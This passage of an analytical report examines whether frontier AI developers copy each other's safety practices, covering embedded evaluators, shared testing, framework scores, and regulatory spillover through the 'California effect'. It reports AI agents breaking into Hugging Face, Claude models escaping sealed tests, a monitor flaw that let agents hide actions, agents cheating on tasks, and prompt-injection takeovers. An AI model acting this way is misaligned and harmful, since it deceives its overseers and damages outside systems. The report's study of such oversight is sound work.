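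OpenAI also had its own reasons to act, since its framework called for stronger safeguards at the High threshold whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also described work with American and British government institutes to find weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The American institute had been evaluating the abilities of OpenAI's models in areas including chemistry and biology for more than a year.

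Anthropic and OpenAI probably added safeguards within months of each other because their models were becoming good at biology at about the same time. Anthropic's example may still have made it harder for OpenAI to release ChatGPT agent without such safeguards. A developer that added classifiers before its own tests showed a need for them would be better evidence of matching.

### Testing each other's models

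In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI called the exercise "a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation".

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially how they responded to attempted misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at putting higher-priority instructions first, such as a developer's rules over a user's request, but less good at resisting jailbreaks. Anthropic also found that most of the models from both companies had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

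Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to act together here, so neither was matching the other. They acted at the same time, so the order of events can't show that one followed the other, and the common design was part of the agreement. Their stated reasons were about cooperation. Anthropic hoped to establish good practices for this kind of testing, and OpenAI wanted to show how developers could work together.

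The exercise could still contribute to a race to the top, because a company whose model does badly in a rival's published tests has a reason to improve it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it released after the tests, was better at avoiding flattery and resisting misuse. But OpenAI had probably been working on both problems anyway.

The companies tested only each other's public models, and they relaxed some of the safeguards that normally operate outside a model because these would have interfered with the results. Each company therefore learned how the other's models behaved with less protection, which is useful, but not how well the relaxed safeguards worked. This meant it was still difficult for either company to judge whether the other was being careful.

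### A pledge on embedded evaluators

The clearest case of one developer responding to another began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the rate at which they made AI models more capable. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up the development of its successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

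Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier developers would let evaluators work inside their companies, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else did. The evaluators would have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said he wanted the plan to encourage a race to the top.

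Altman responded the same day. He agreed with Amodei about slowing down and said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This is strong evidence that he was matching Amodei's pledge, because he promised the same unusual kind of access within hours and named Amodei. However, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

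OpenAI had already tried a version of the practice. From 21 July to 11 August, it let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine the system it uses to monitor its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary became public more than two months later.

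METR had been developing this kind of work for some time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on an earlier exercise in which an embedded tester looked for weaknesses, and on access that developers gave METR to their most capable internal models. So OpenAI didn't need Amodei's essay to learn that outsiders could work inside a developer. The essay added a public promise to make the arrangement permanent and much more open. The idea of safety frameworks had also passed from METR to Anthropic.

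### The White House accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump presented a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

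It is also less demanding than Amodei's proposal. A company could satisfy the quoted promise by hiring an auditor for a few weeks, without giving anyone employee-like access. Amodei later wrote that the accord called for steps similar to those he had proposed. If officials took the idea from his essay, Anthropic influenced Google and Meta through a government, as it may have done with the Seoul commitments. But the two companies promised less than Anthropic had.

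The accord makes later conduct harder to interpret, because a company that brought in evaluators after 29 September might have been keeping a promise to the president. The best evidence of matching comes from the seventeen days before the accord, when Altman made his pledge and Musk wrote "Dario is right" without committing his company to anything. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. On this evidence, one rival matched the pledge quickly and the others mostly offered encouragement.

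### What Anthropic did

On 18 September, six days after the essay, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as promising access "comparable to an employee's", including the chance to follow training and speak directly to staff.

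Accenture was a questionable choice for an independent evaluator because it and Anthropic had announced a joint business group the previous December, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted, and Anthropic would pay it directly for the evaluations. On the day the evaluation arrangement was announced, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic said that governments or a shared fund should eventually fund the work.

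Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, was much closer to what Amodei had promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had desks and computers at Anthropic, and about as much access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic encouraged staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

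METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can remove material in certain narrow categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a removal. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic report and needed the company's approval to publish. Accenture's work was still at an early stage, and it had less access than METR.

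The evaluators also influenced these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. On 14 October, METR published its own proposal for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic was the first developer to move, but METR, which wanted access on reasonable terms, was pushing it to go further.

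### What OpenAI did

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's pledge and a month after Anthropic's announcement about METR. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes what each organisation would do. Apollo Research would place six people in OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR would look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well. Transluce would spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire would study what happens inside the models during training.

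The table compares the most important terms at the two companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | METR assesses risks, incidents and company practices | Each organisation studies an agreed set of questions |
| Contact with staff | Employees may treat METR's team much like colleagues | Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement to talk substantively with staff it hasn't approved |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | No access to staff messages on Slack; access depends on the agreed task |
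| Publication | No veto over METR's findings; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its findings; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

OpenAI only partly matched Anthropic's practice. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She thought this mattered because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI could approve individual members of many of the outside teams and withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property.

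An even more basic difference is that Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether a company does what it promises, and Mowshowitz noted that none of OpenAI's four projects covers this. An assessor could assess one training run very well without discovering that the company had ignored its own rules elsewhere.

However, OpenAI gave outsiders a good deal of access. Its assessors can use unreleased models and nonpublic training data and monitoring records, and they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said that the company was opening up some of its researchers' most sensitive tools. A spokesperson said that no standards existed yet for such assessments and that OpenAI expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

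Evaluators often get less time than even these limited projects give them. NPR reported that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its GPT-6 Astra model before release, but then gave SecureBio four. A standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted suggests that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators also became more like Anthropic's. After the pilot in July, METR and Redwood could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted. In November, OpenAI agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable, and to let Apollo explain how redactions had affected its conclusions. Anthropic had given METR a similar right a month earlier. But METR and Redwood had already asked for more openness after the pilot, so both companies may have been responding to the evaluators.

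By November, OpenAI was also justifying its programme on the grounds that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noted that its announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI was also under legal pressure from California, which sued it that same week over the Hugging Face attack and what the state called 80 incidents of lost control.

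Altman matched Anthropic's pledge within hours, but by December OpenAI had only partly matched Anthropic's practice. His response to Amodei is good evidence that a rival's example can lead a developer to make a promise. The evidence that Anthropic's example led to the November agreements is weaker, because by then OpenAI also had to honour the accord and respond to an accident, and it could build on its own earlier pilot.

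### Can the evaluators be independent?

Both companies choose their own evaluators, which gives them power even over evaluators they don't pay. An organisation that publishes a harsh report risks losing access to the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power", and argued that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

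METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, but it accepts free use of their models. It has acknowledged that this, along with its access to unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such connections are hard to avoid in a field with only a few dozen evaluation organisations, but they could make a favourable report from METR less convincing.

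In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduced posts in which he said OpenAI had told him he was being fired for the way he communicated with METR, without giving details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was that he had warned about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents are thinking.

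Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three warned that their dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to work with outsiders.

OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

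Neither side has published enough to show who is right. Balesni had also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but the company signed an agreement with METR the next month. The possible effect on other employees is harder to rule out, because it doesn't depend on why OpenAI acted. Employees who suspect that someone lost a job for talking to evaluators may say less to them, and the evaluators would have no easy way to find out what they hadn't been told.

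### Two pauses with separate causes

Developers can also take similar steps at about the same time without matching each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in summer 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

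Although Anthropic acted after OpenAI, each company had its own accident to deal with. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, while Anthropic had discovered that Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic stopped the kind of evaluation in which its own incidents had happened, so OpenAI's example is hardly needed to explain the decision.

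The accidents themselves may have affected both companies. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should behave as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. A company that becomes more careful for this reason is learning from a rival's failure. That can reduce risk as well as copying a rival's good practice does, but it is not evidence that a developer can raise standards by setting an example.

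Anthropic announced a more deliberate slowdown on 30 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. But a six-week delay is probably a far greater sacrifice for a developer than giving a few outsiders desks. If a rival that had no recent accident of its own delayed a model for the same reason, that would be much better evidence of a race to the top than anything that happened with evaluators.

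### When Anthropic follows

Anthropic may have followed OpenAI in having outsiders investigate accidents. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and published their findings in August. By early October, METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide. The order of events and the choice of METR are both consistent with Anthropic matching OpenAI's practice. But METR is an obvious choice for this work, and Anthropic was already facing questions about what its models had done, so it could have brought in METR without OpenAI's example.

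OpenAI's restricted summer pilot also came before Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Amodei may have known about the pilot, or he may have taken the idea from METR's earlier work. Anthropic then introduced a more open version, and OpenAI expanded its own programme afterwards. In either case, describing Anthropic as the leader and OpenAI as the follower leaves out OpenAI's earlier pilot.

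Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has included a promise to follow rivals in some cases. According to GovAI, if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor is using a more effective safeguard, it will make a significant effort to match that standard, provided it can do so at a similar cost.

Suppose Calder introduces a classifier that blocks 98% of attempts to get weapons advice and adds 3% to its computing costs, while Northgate's blocks 90%. If Northgate had made the same promise as Anthropic and could see reliable figures, it would have to make a serious effort to match Calder's standard when doing so added about 3% to its own computing costs. If its different systems raised that to 15%, it could reasonably refuse.

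This clause could help with the trust problem in the assurance game. Calder has less to fear from being careful first if it believes Northgate will follow. But two companies with identical clauses could wait for each other forever, since the clause doesn't require either to improve first.

Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is strong enough and whether the costs are comparable. Developers know little about each other's internal safeguards, so it may rarely have strong evidence. Embedded evaluators may not provide it either. METR has worked with both companies, but it keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other researchers, and both companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. The clause would be more convincing if Anthropic announced each use of it and named the rival and the safeguard.

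### Has anyone copied Risk Reports or roadmaps?

Anthropic introduced two other practices in February 2026 that it would presumably like rivals to copy. It promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. These reports go further than a system card by assessing the company's overall level of risk and explaining why it decided to go ahead. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that the company will publicly grade itself on, such as finding testing methods that surpass the combined work of hundreds of outside testers.

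GovAI wrote in March that no other frontier developer explained its decisions in this structured way, but Anthropic had introduced the reports only about three weeks earlier, so rivals had had little time to respond. No rival appears to have published a direct equivalent of either document by December. OpenAI prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and its agreement with Transluce includes access to some of that documentation. But giving a chosen assessor this access is different from publishing a regular report that anyone can criticise.

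If other companies start publishing reports like Anthropic's Risk Reports, it may be hard to tell whether they are following Anthropic. GovAI found that the information in Risk Reports broadly matches what developers have to give regulators in California and what is expected under the European Union's code of practice. A company that had already written this information up for a regulator could publish a version with little extra work. Copies of Anthropic's roadmap would be stronger evidence of its influence, because the roadmap gives the public much more detail about future plans than existing laws require.

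## Which safety practices spread between developers, and which do not?

Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators within hours, but no rival appeared to have copied Anthropic's Risk Reports ten months after it introduced them. Broader comparisons of companies show that other safety practices have spread just as unevenly.

In December 2025, METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements, and it had listed no newer count by the following spring. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published first, and their frameworks have all nine elements. The last column below excludes these three, so it better shows which elements spread.

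| Element | All twelve frameworks | The nine later frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on use | 12 | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 | 9 |
| Rules for updating the framework | 12 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | 4 |

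Among the later companies, only Meta, G42 and Microsoft included every element, while Cohere included four. The three elements that every company included are easy to satisfy, because almost any company that sells a model already puts some limits on its use, can name someone responsible, and can say it will revise the document. Promising to halt a release is riskier because the company might actually have to halt one.

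These counts don't show that one company took an element from another, since the Seoul commitments had asked every signatory for several of them.

### What a clause can hide

METR counts both Amazon and xAI as having security for model weights. Amazon spends nearly three pages on the subject and names the encryption standards it uses. xAI writes that its security is good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor", but hardly explains how. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind recommends stricter security for models that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it.

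Thresholds vary just as much. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure how strong the twelve frameworks are. They scored each framework on 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it covers the subject in moderate detail, and 100% if nothing is missing. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

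Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The six companies with all nine of METR's elements scored from 18% to 34%. Amazon lacks one element but tied with Microsoft, which has all nine.

The two comparisons differ most over halting development. METR credits eight companies with setting conditions for doing so. On a similar criterion, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta 50% and the other five 25% or less. They also gave 50% to xAI, which METR doesn't credit with any such condition. xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances, and reviewers can evidently disagree about whether such hedged wording is a commitment.

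A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, up from 51% in an earlier version of the study. This combined score exceeds the median most in governance (75% against 20%) and least in risk analysis (39% against 17%). Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could already copy good governance from banks or nuclear plants but mostly haven't, and that perhaps nobody knows how to do some of the risk analysis yet.

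These scores rate what companies have written, and companies may do more or less than that. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (another name for a system card), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A company can also score well for having a threshold even if it is set far too high. SaferAI disclosed that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, but G42's result still deserves some caution.

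### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, two months before the first framework, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised to:

- test their models, with help from outsiders
- share information about risks
- protect model weights
- reward people who report flaws
- label AI-generated images and audio, for example with watermarks
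- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- study risks to society
- use AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%.

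All sixteen companies had made the same promises, so we can compare how well they kept each one without adjusting for who signed. The average score was 92% for labelling AI content, 34% for rewarding people who report flaws, and 17% for protecting weights. The labelling average is inflated because eight companies made no images or audio and passed automatically, but the other eight averaged 84%. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every risk listed in the commitments.

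The paper also gives the average for weight security as 22.9%. That can't be right if, as the paper reports, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, because the average would then be at most 20.8%. The other, lower average it gives is consistent with those scores.

The 17% figure probably understates how well companies protect their weights. Companies have good reason to say little about their defences, since the details may help an attacker. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so a promise about weights made little sense for them. But at least one company had published enough to pass each of the three questions on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

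Some of the promises were too vague to score with much confidence. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 76% of the time before discussing the rest. Meta passed the question on protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. The forum may help practices spread, but its members include the most advanced American developers, which might have scored well without it. Wang and colleagues also counted membership as evidence on one of the 30 questions, though this explains only about 3 points of the gap.

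Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's authors, had already said in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) that it wasn't clear whether companies would have taken the same steps without the commitments. The paper doesn't settle this, because it has no comparison group of companies that made no commitments.

### What companies were doing in 2026

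For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

The top three companies all worked with outside testers and ran bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Meta's bounties also covered catastrophic risks. But the reviewers found that almost no company let independent experts check its safety evaluations, and OpenAI acknowledged that outside testing finished only after many of its staff had been using a model for some time. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. None of the nine had run a trial on its flagship model like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4, which measured how much the model helped people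 cause harm.

Outside testing has spread unevenly, even where the same tester is available to every developer. METR has tested models in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic since March 2023, according to its *Featured Research*. In 2025, it tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without either company's involvement.

The index is a poor guide to whether developers are catching up with the leader, because its indicators and reviewers changed between editions and the result depends on which editions are compared. The Future of Life Institute graded seven of the same companies in July 2025, and six of them scored higher a year later. Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01 while Anthropic hardly moved, which would fit a race to the top, but xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Since the winter 2025 edition, however, four companies' grades had fallen and only Meta's had risen.

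### Four explanations for the pattern

A practice might spread because it is cheap, because outsiders can see who lacks it, because it helps a company sell its products, or because rivals can easily copy it. The table checks these explanations against eight practices. The last four columns are rough judgements.

| Practice | How far it has spread | Cost | Visibility | Commercial value | Ease of copying |
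|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on a model's abilities | Nearly everywhere | Low | High | High | Easy |
| Watermarks and similar labels | Most companies that make images or audio | Low | High | Some | Easy |
| Outside testing before release | Mainly the leading developers | Medium | Partial | Some | Medium |
| Bug bounties | About half of the White House signatories by 2024 | Low | High | Some | Easy |
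| Published whistleblower policy | Two of nine developers | Low | High | Little | Easy |
| Human uplift trials | None of nine flagship models in 2026 | Medium | Partial | Little | Medium |
| Weight security against state attackers | Few firm promises | Very high | Low | Some | Hard |
| Halting development | Promised in eight of twelve frameworks, often weakly | Very high | High for the promise, low for the act | Negative | Easy to write, hard to do |

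The burden on developers explains well why some practices are nearly universal and others are rare. Almost all developers describe what their models can do, which takes little effort. Few firmly promise to defend their model weights against a state or to halt development, since either could make them lose their place at the frontier. Several leading developers have also weakened their earlier promises to pause.

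Cost explains less well why the cheaper practices haven't spread. A whistleblower policy takes a little legal work and someone to handle complaints, yet only two of nine developers had published one. In the SaferAI study, eight of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored 0% for internal audit. A company the size of Amazon or Google could easily afford both.

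Visibility could also explain much of the pattern in the table, since outsiders can see a watermark but can't inspect a company's network. But all these comparisons rely mostly on public evidence, so the scores would look much the same if every developer had quietly built excellent defences for its weights. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess weight security for this reason. The apparent link between visibility and spread may therefore come partly from how researchers collect data.

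Some practices have also failed to spread even though their absence is obvious. Anyone can check whether a company's website has a whistleblower policy, or whether its framework sets conditions for halting development. But a gap embarrasses a company only if someone whose opinion matters to it cares about the gap, and specialists may be the only people who notice a missing audit clause.

Commercial value helps explain why companies report some things and not others. A report on a model's abilities also advertises the model, and Wang and colleagues thought market forces clearly encouraged such reporting. Information that customers need less, or that competitors could use, is harder to find. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score on an academic index of how much companies disclose about their models fell from 58 out of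 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed less about training data, computing power and what happened after release. Part of this fall may come from new questions and newly included companies such as xAI, which scored 14.

Weight security does not fit this explanation well. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, so it should want to protect them even without outside scrutiny. Developers may be protecting their weights and keeping the details private. They may also stop short of defending against hostile states, because most of the harm from a theft by a state would fall on others.

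Watermarks probably spread partly because they are easy to copy. Six of the eight companies that make images or audio sit on the steering committee of an industry body that sets a shared standard for labelling content, so they didn't each have to invent one. Developers can't easily copy defences that their rivals keep secret.

A developer could copy many practices by adding a paragraph to its framework. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has the best score. G42 has a committee of senior managers for AI risk and promises an outside audit every year. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Both companies' frameworks are public, yet those five developers had not made equally strong promises when SaferAI scored them.

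Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out. The leading companies may also pay little attention to what smaller companies promise. If so, a race to the top would mostly spread practices that start with a close rival, and the leaders might not adopt a good idea from a smaller company such as G42.

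### Who keeps control

Many of the inexpensive practices that haven't spread would let others challenge management. An independent auditor might find that a company had broken its own rules, and a whistleblower might tell a regulator. None of the twelve frameworks promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. By contrast, a company can publish a model card or watermark its models' output without giving anyone else a say in its decisions.

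One of SaferAI's results supports this idea. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. This was the strongest part of their decision-making rules. Companies were much less willing to name an independent person who could object to those decisions.

OpenAI's partial match of Anthropic's evaluator programme also fits, since control over the evaluators was what OpenAI was least willing to give up.

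There are exceptions. OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse management's decisions, Naver's gives its board the final say, and Anthropic gave up any veto over findings in its agreement with METR. Loss of control also can't explain why no company ran an uplift trial on its latest flagship model, since a company can run one itself and decide what to publish. This explanation comes from the same data it is meant to explain, so it needs testing on other data.

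### Data that could separate the explanations

An independent auditor could publish a single grade for each developer's weight security, based on the sort of attacker it could stop, without revealing much that a thief could use. If most developers turned out to have strong defences, the low scores would reflect secrecy, and strong security would have spread without much public pressure. If most had weak defences, cost or difficulty would better explain the scores.

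Developers could also report how much they spend on safeguards and how long those safeguards delay a release. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether a rival lacks a safeguard because skipping it saves a lot of money or because the rival doesn't think it matters.

Visibility is easier to test because new rankings make some safety problems public for the first time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* described a ranking that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The tracker also measures how often attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. These attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open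 model from NVIDIA. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the results will start a race to the top.

If visibility matters, developers with poor results should improve faster on the published tests than on similar tests that Gray Swan keeps private. The private tests matter because a developer could train its model to do well on the public ones without making it safer in general. If commercial value matters more, developers should fix their models' vulnerability to hidden instructions, which can harm customers directly, before they fix weaknesses in their safeguards against biological weapons, even though the tracker covers both.

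To test the control explanation, researchers could record when each developer adopted a practice, whether the practice gave an outsider any power, and whether a close rival already had it. They would need to do this separately for practices that the law now requires.

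## Can strict rules in one large market raise practice elsewhere?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework. New York and the European Union also have rules, but most of the people a dangerous model could harm live outside these places. They gain from these laws only if developers take the same precautions everywhere or other governments copy the rules. Legal scholars have argued for fifty years about whether strict rules spread in these ways or companies move to places with weaker ones.

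### Delaware and its customers

The argument began with American corporate law, which governs how managers treat shareholders. A company follows the law of the state where it registers, even if it has no offices there, and can switch states cheaply. For about a century, most large American companies have chosen Delaware. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) reports that company fees averaged 17% of the state's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, so Delaware had good reason to offer laws that companies liked.

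In 1974, the law professor William Cary argued that managers decide where a company registers, so a state that wants registration fees will favour managers over shareholders. Other states, he said, then have to do the same or lose their companies. He called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted Congress to set national standards.

Ralph Winter replied three years later that Cary had overlooked investors. If a state's law lets managers cheat shareholders, Winter argued, companies registered there will have lower share prices and pay more to raise money. Some will fail, and others will become cheap targets for a buyer who replaces the managers. He therefore expected managers who want to keep their jobs to choose laws that investors trust, and states to race to the top.

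Cary and Winter both assumed that states compete for companies. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar later questioned this, partly because other states hadn't copied Delaware's high fees and specialist court. Romano answers that other states compete defensively, by updating their laws so that local companies don't leave. She thinks the results have generally been good for shareholders. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) notes that Lucian Bebchuk, by contrast, argued that competition produces undesirable rules in several areas of corporate law.

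Even if Winter was right about Delaware, his argument doesn't transfer well to AI. Romano points out that the costs of bad corporate law fall almost entirely on managers and shareholders, and shareholders can respond by selling. If a careless developer's model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will have no stake in the company. Investors might worry about lawsuits, but they have much less reason to insist on strict safety rules than on good corporate law.

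### California and its cars

A state has more power over companies that sell to its residents than over companies that only register there. The political scientist David Vogel described this in *Trading Up* (1995), where he called the spread of strict rules from a large market to other places the "California effect". His main example was rules on car exhaust.

California limited emissions from new cars before the federal government did. By 1967, several other states were preparing to follow, and carmakers told Congress that they needed a single national standard because building cars to different standards would be too expensive. Congress barred every state except California from setting its own standards, and in 1970 it required uniform national limits (Harrington, McConnell and Walls, *Who's in the Driver's Seat?*).

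California used its exception to set stricter rules. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that without this pressure, carmakers would have taken longer to develop the technology for cleaner exhaust. That technology included the catalytic converter, now standard equipment. Once a company had designed one for California, it could fit the same device to cars sold anywhere.

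Other governments then moved closer to California's rules. When Congress tightened the national standards in 1990, the Los Angeles Times (1990) wrote that the state's biggest victory was probably the new standards' broad support for its own strict controls. The next year, a group of north-eastern states pledged to adopt California's low-emission vehicle programme, according to the consultancy MJBA (2018).

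Companies can help a rule spread after they have paid to meet it. In the 1980s, German carmakers exported heavily to the United States and already built cars that could meet its stricter emission limits. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, describe how this strengthened the German government's support for tougher standards across the European Community. German carmakers stood to gain from those standards because some European rivals were less prepared, though Germany was also worried about acid rain.

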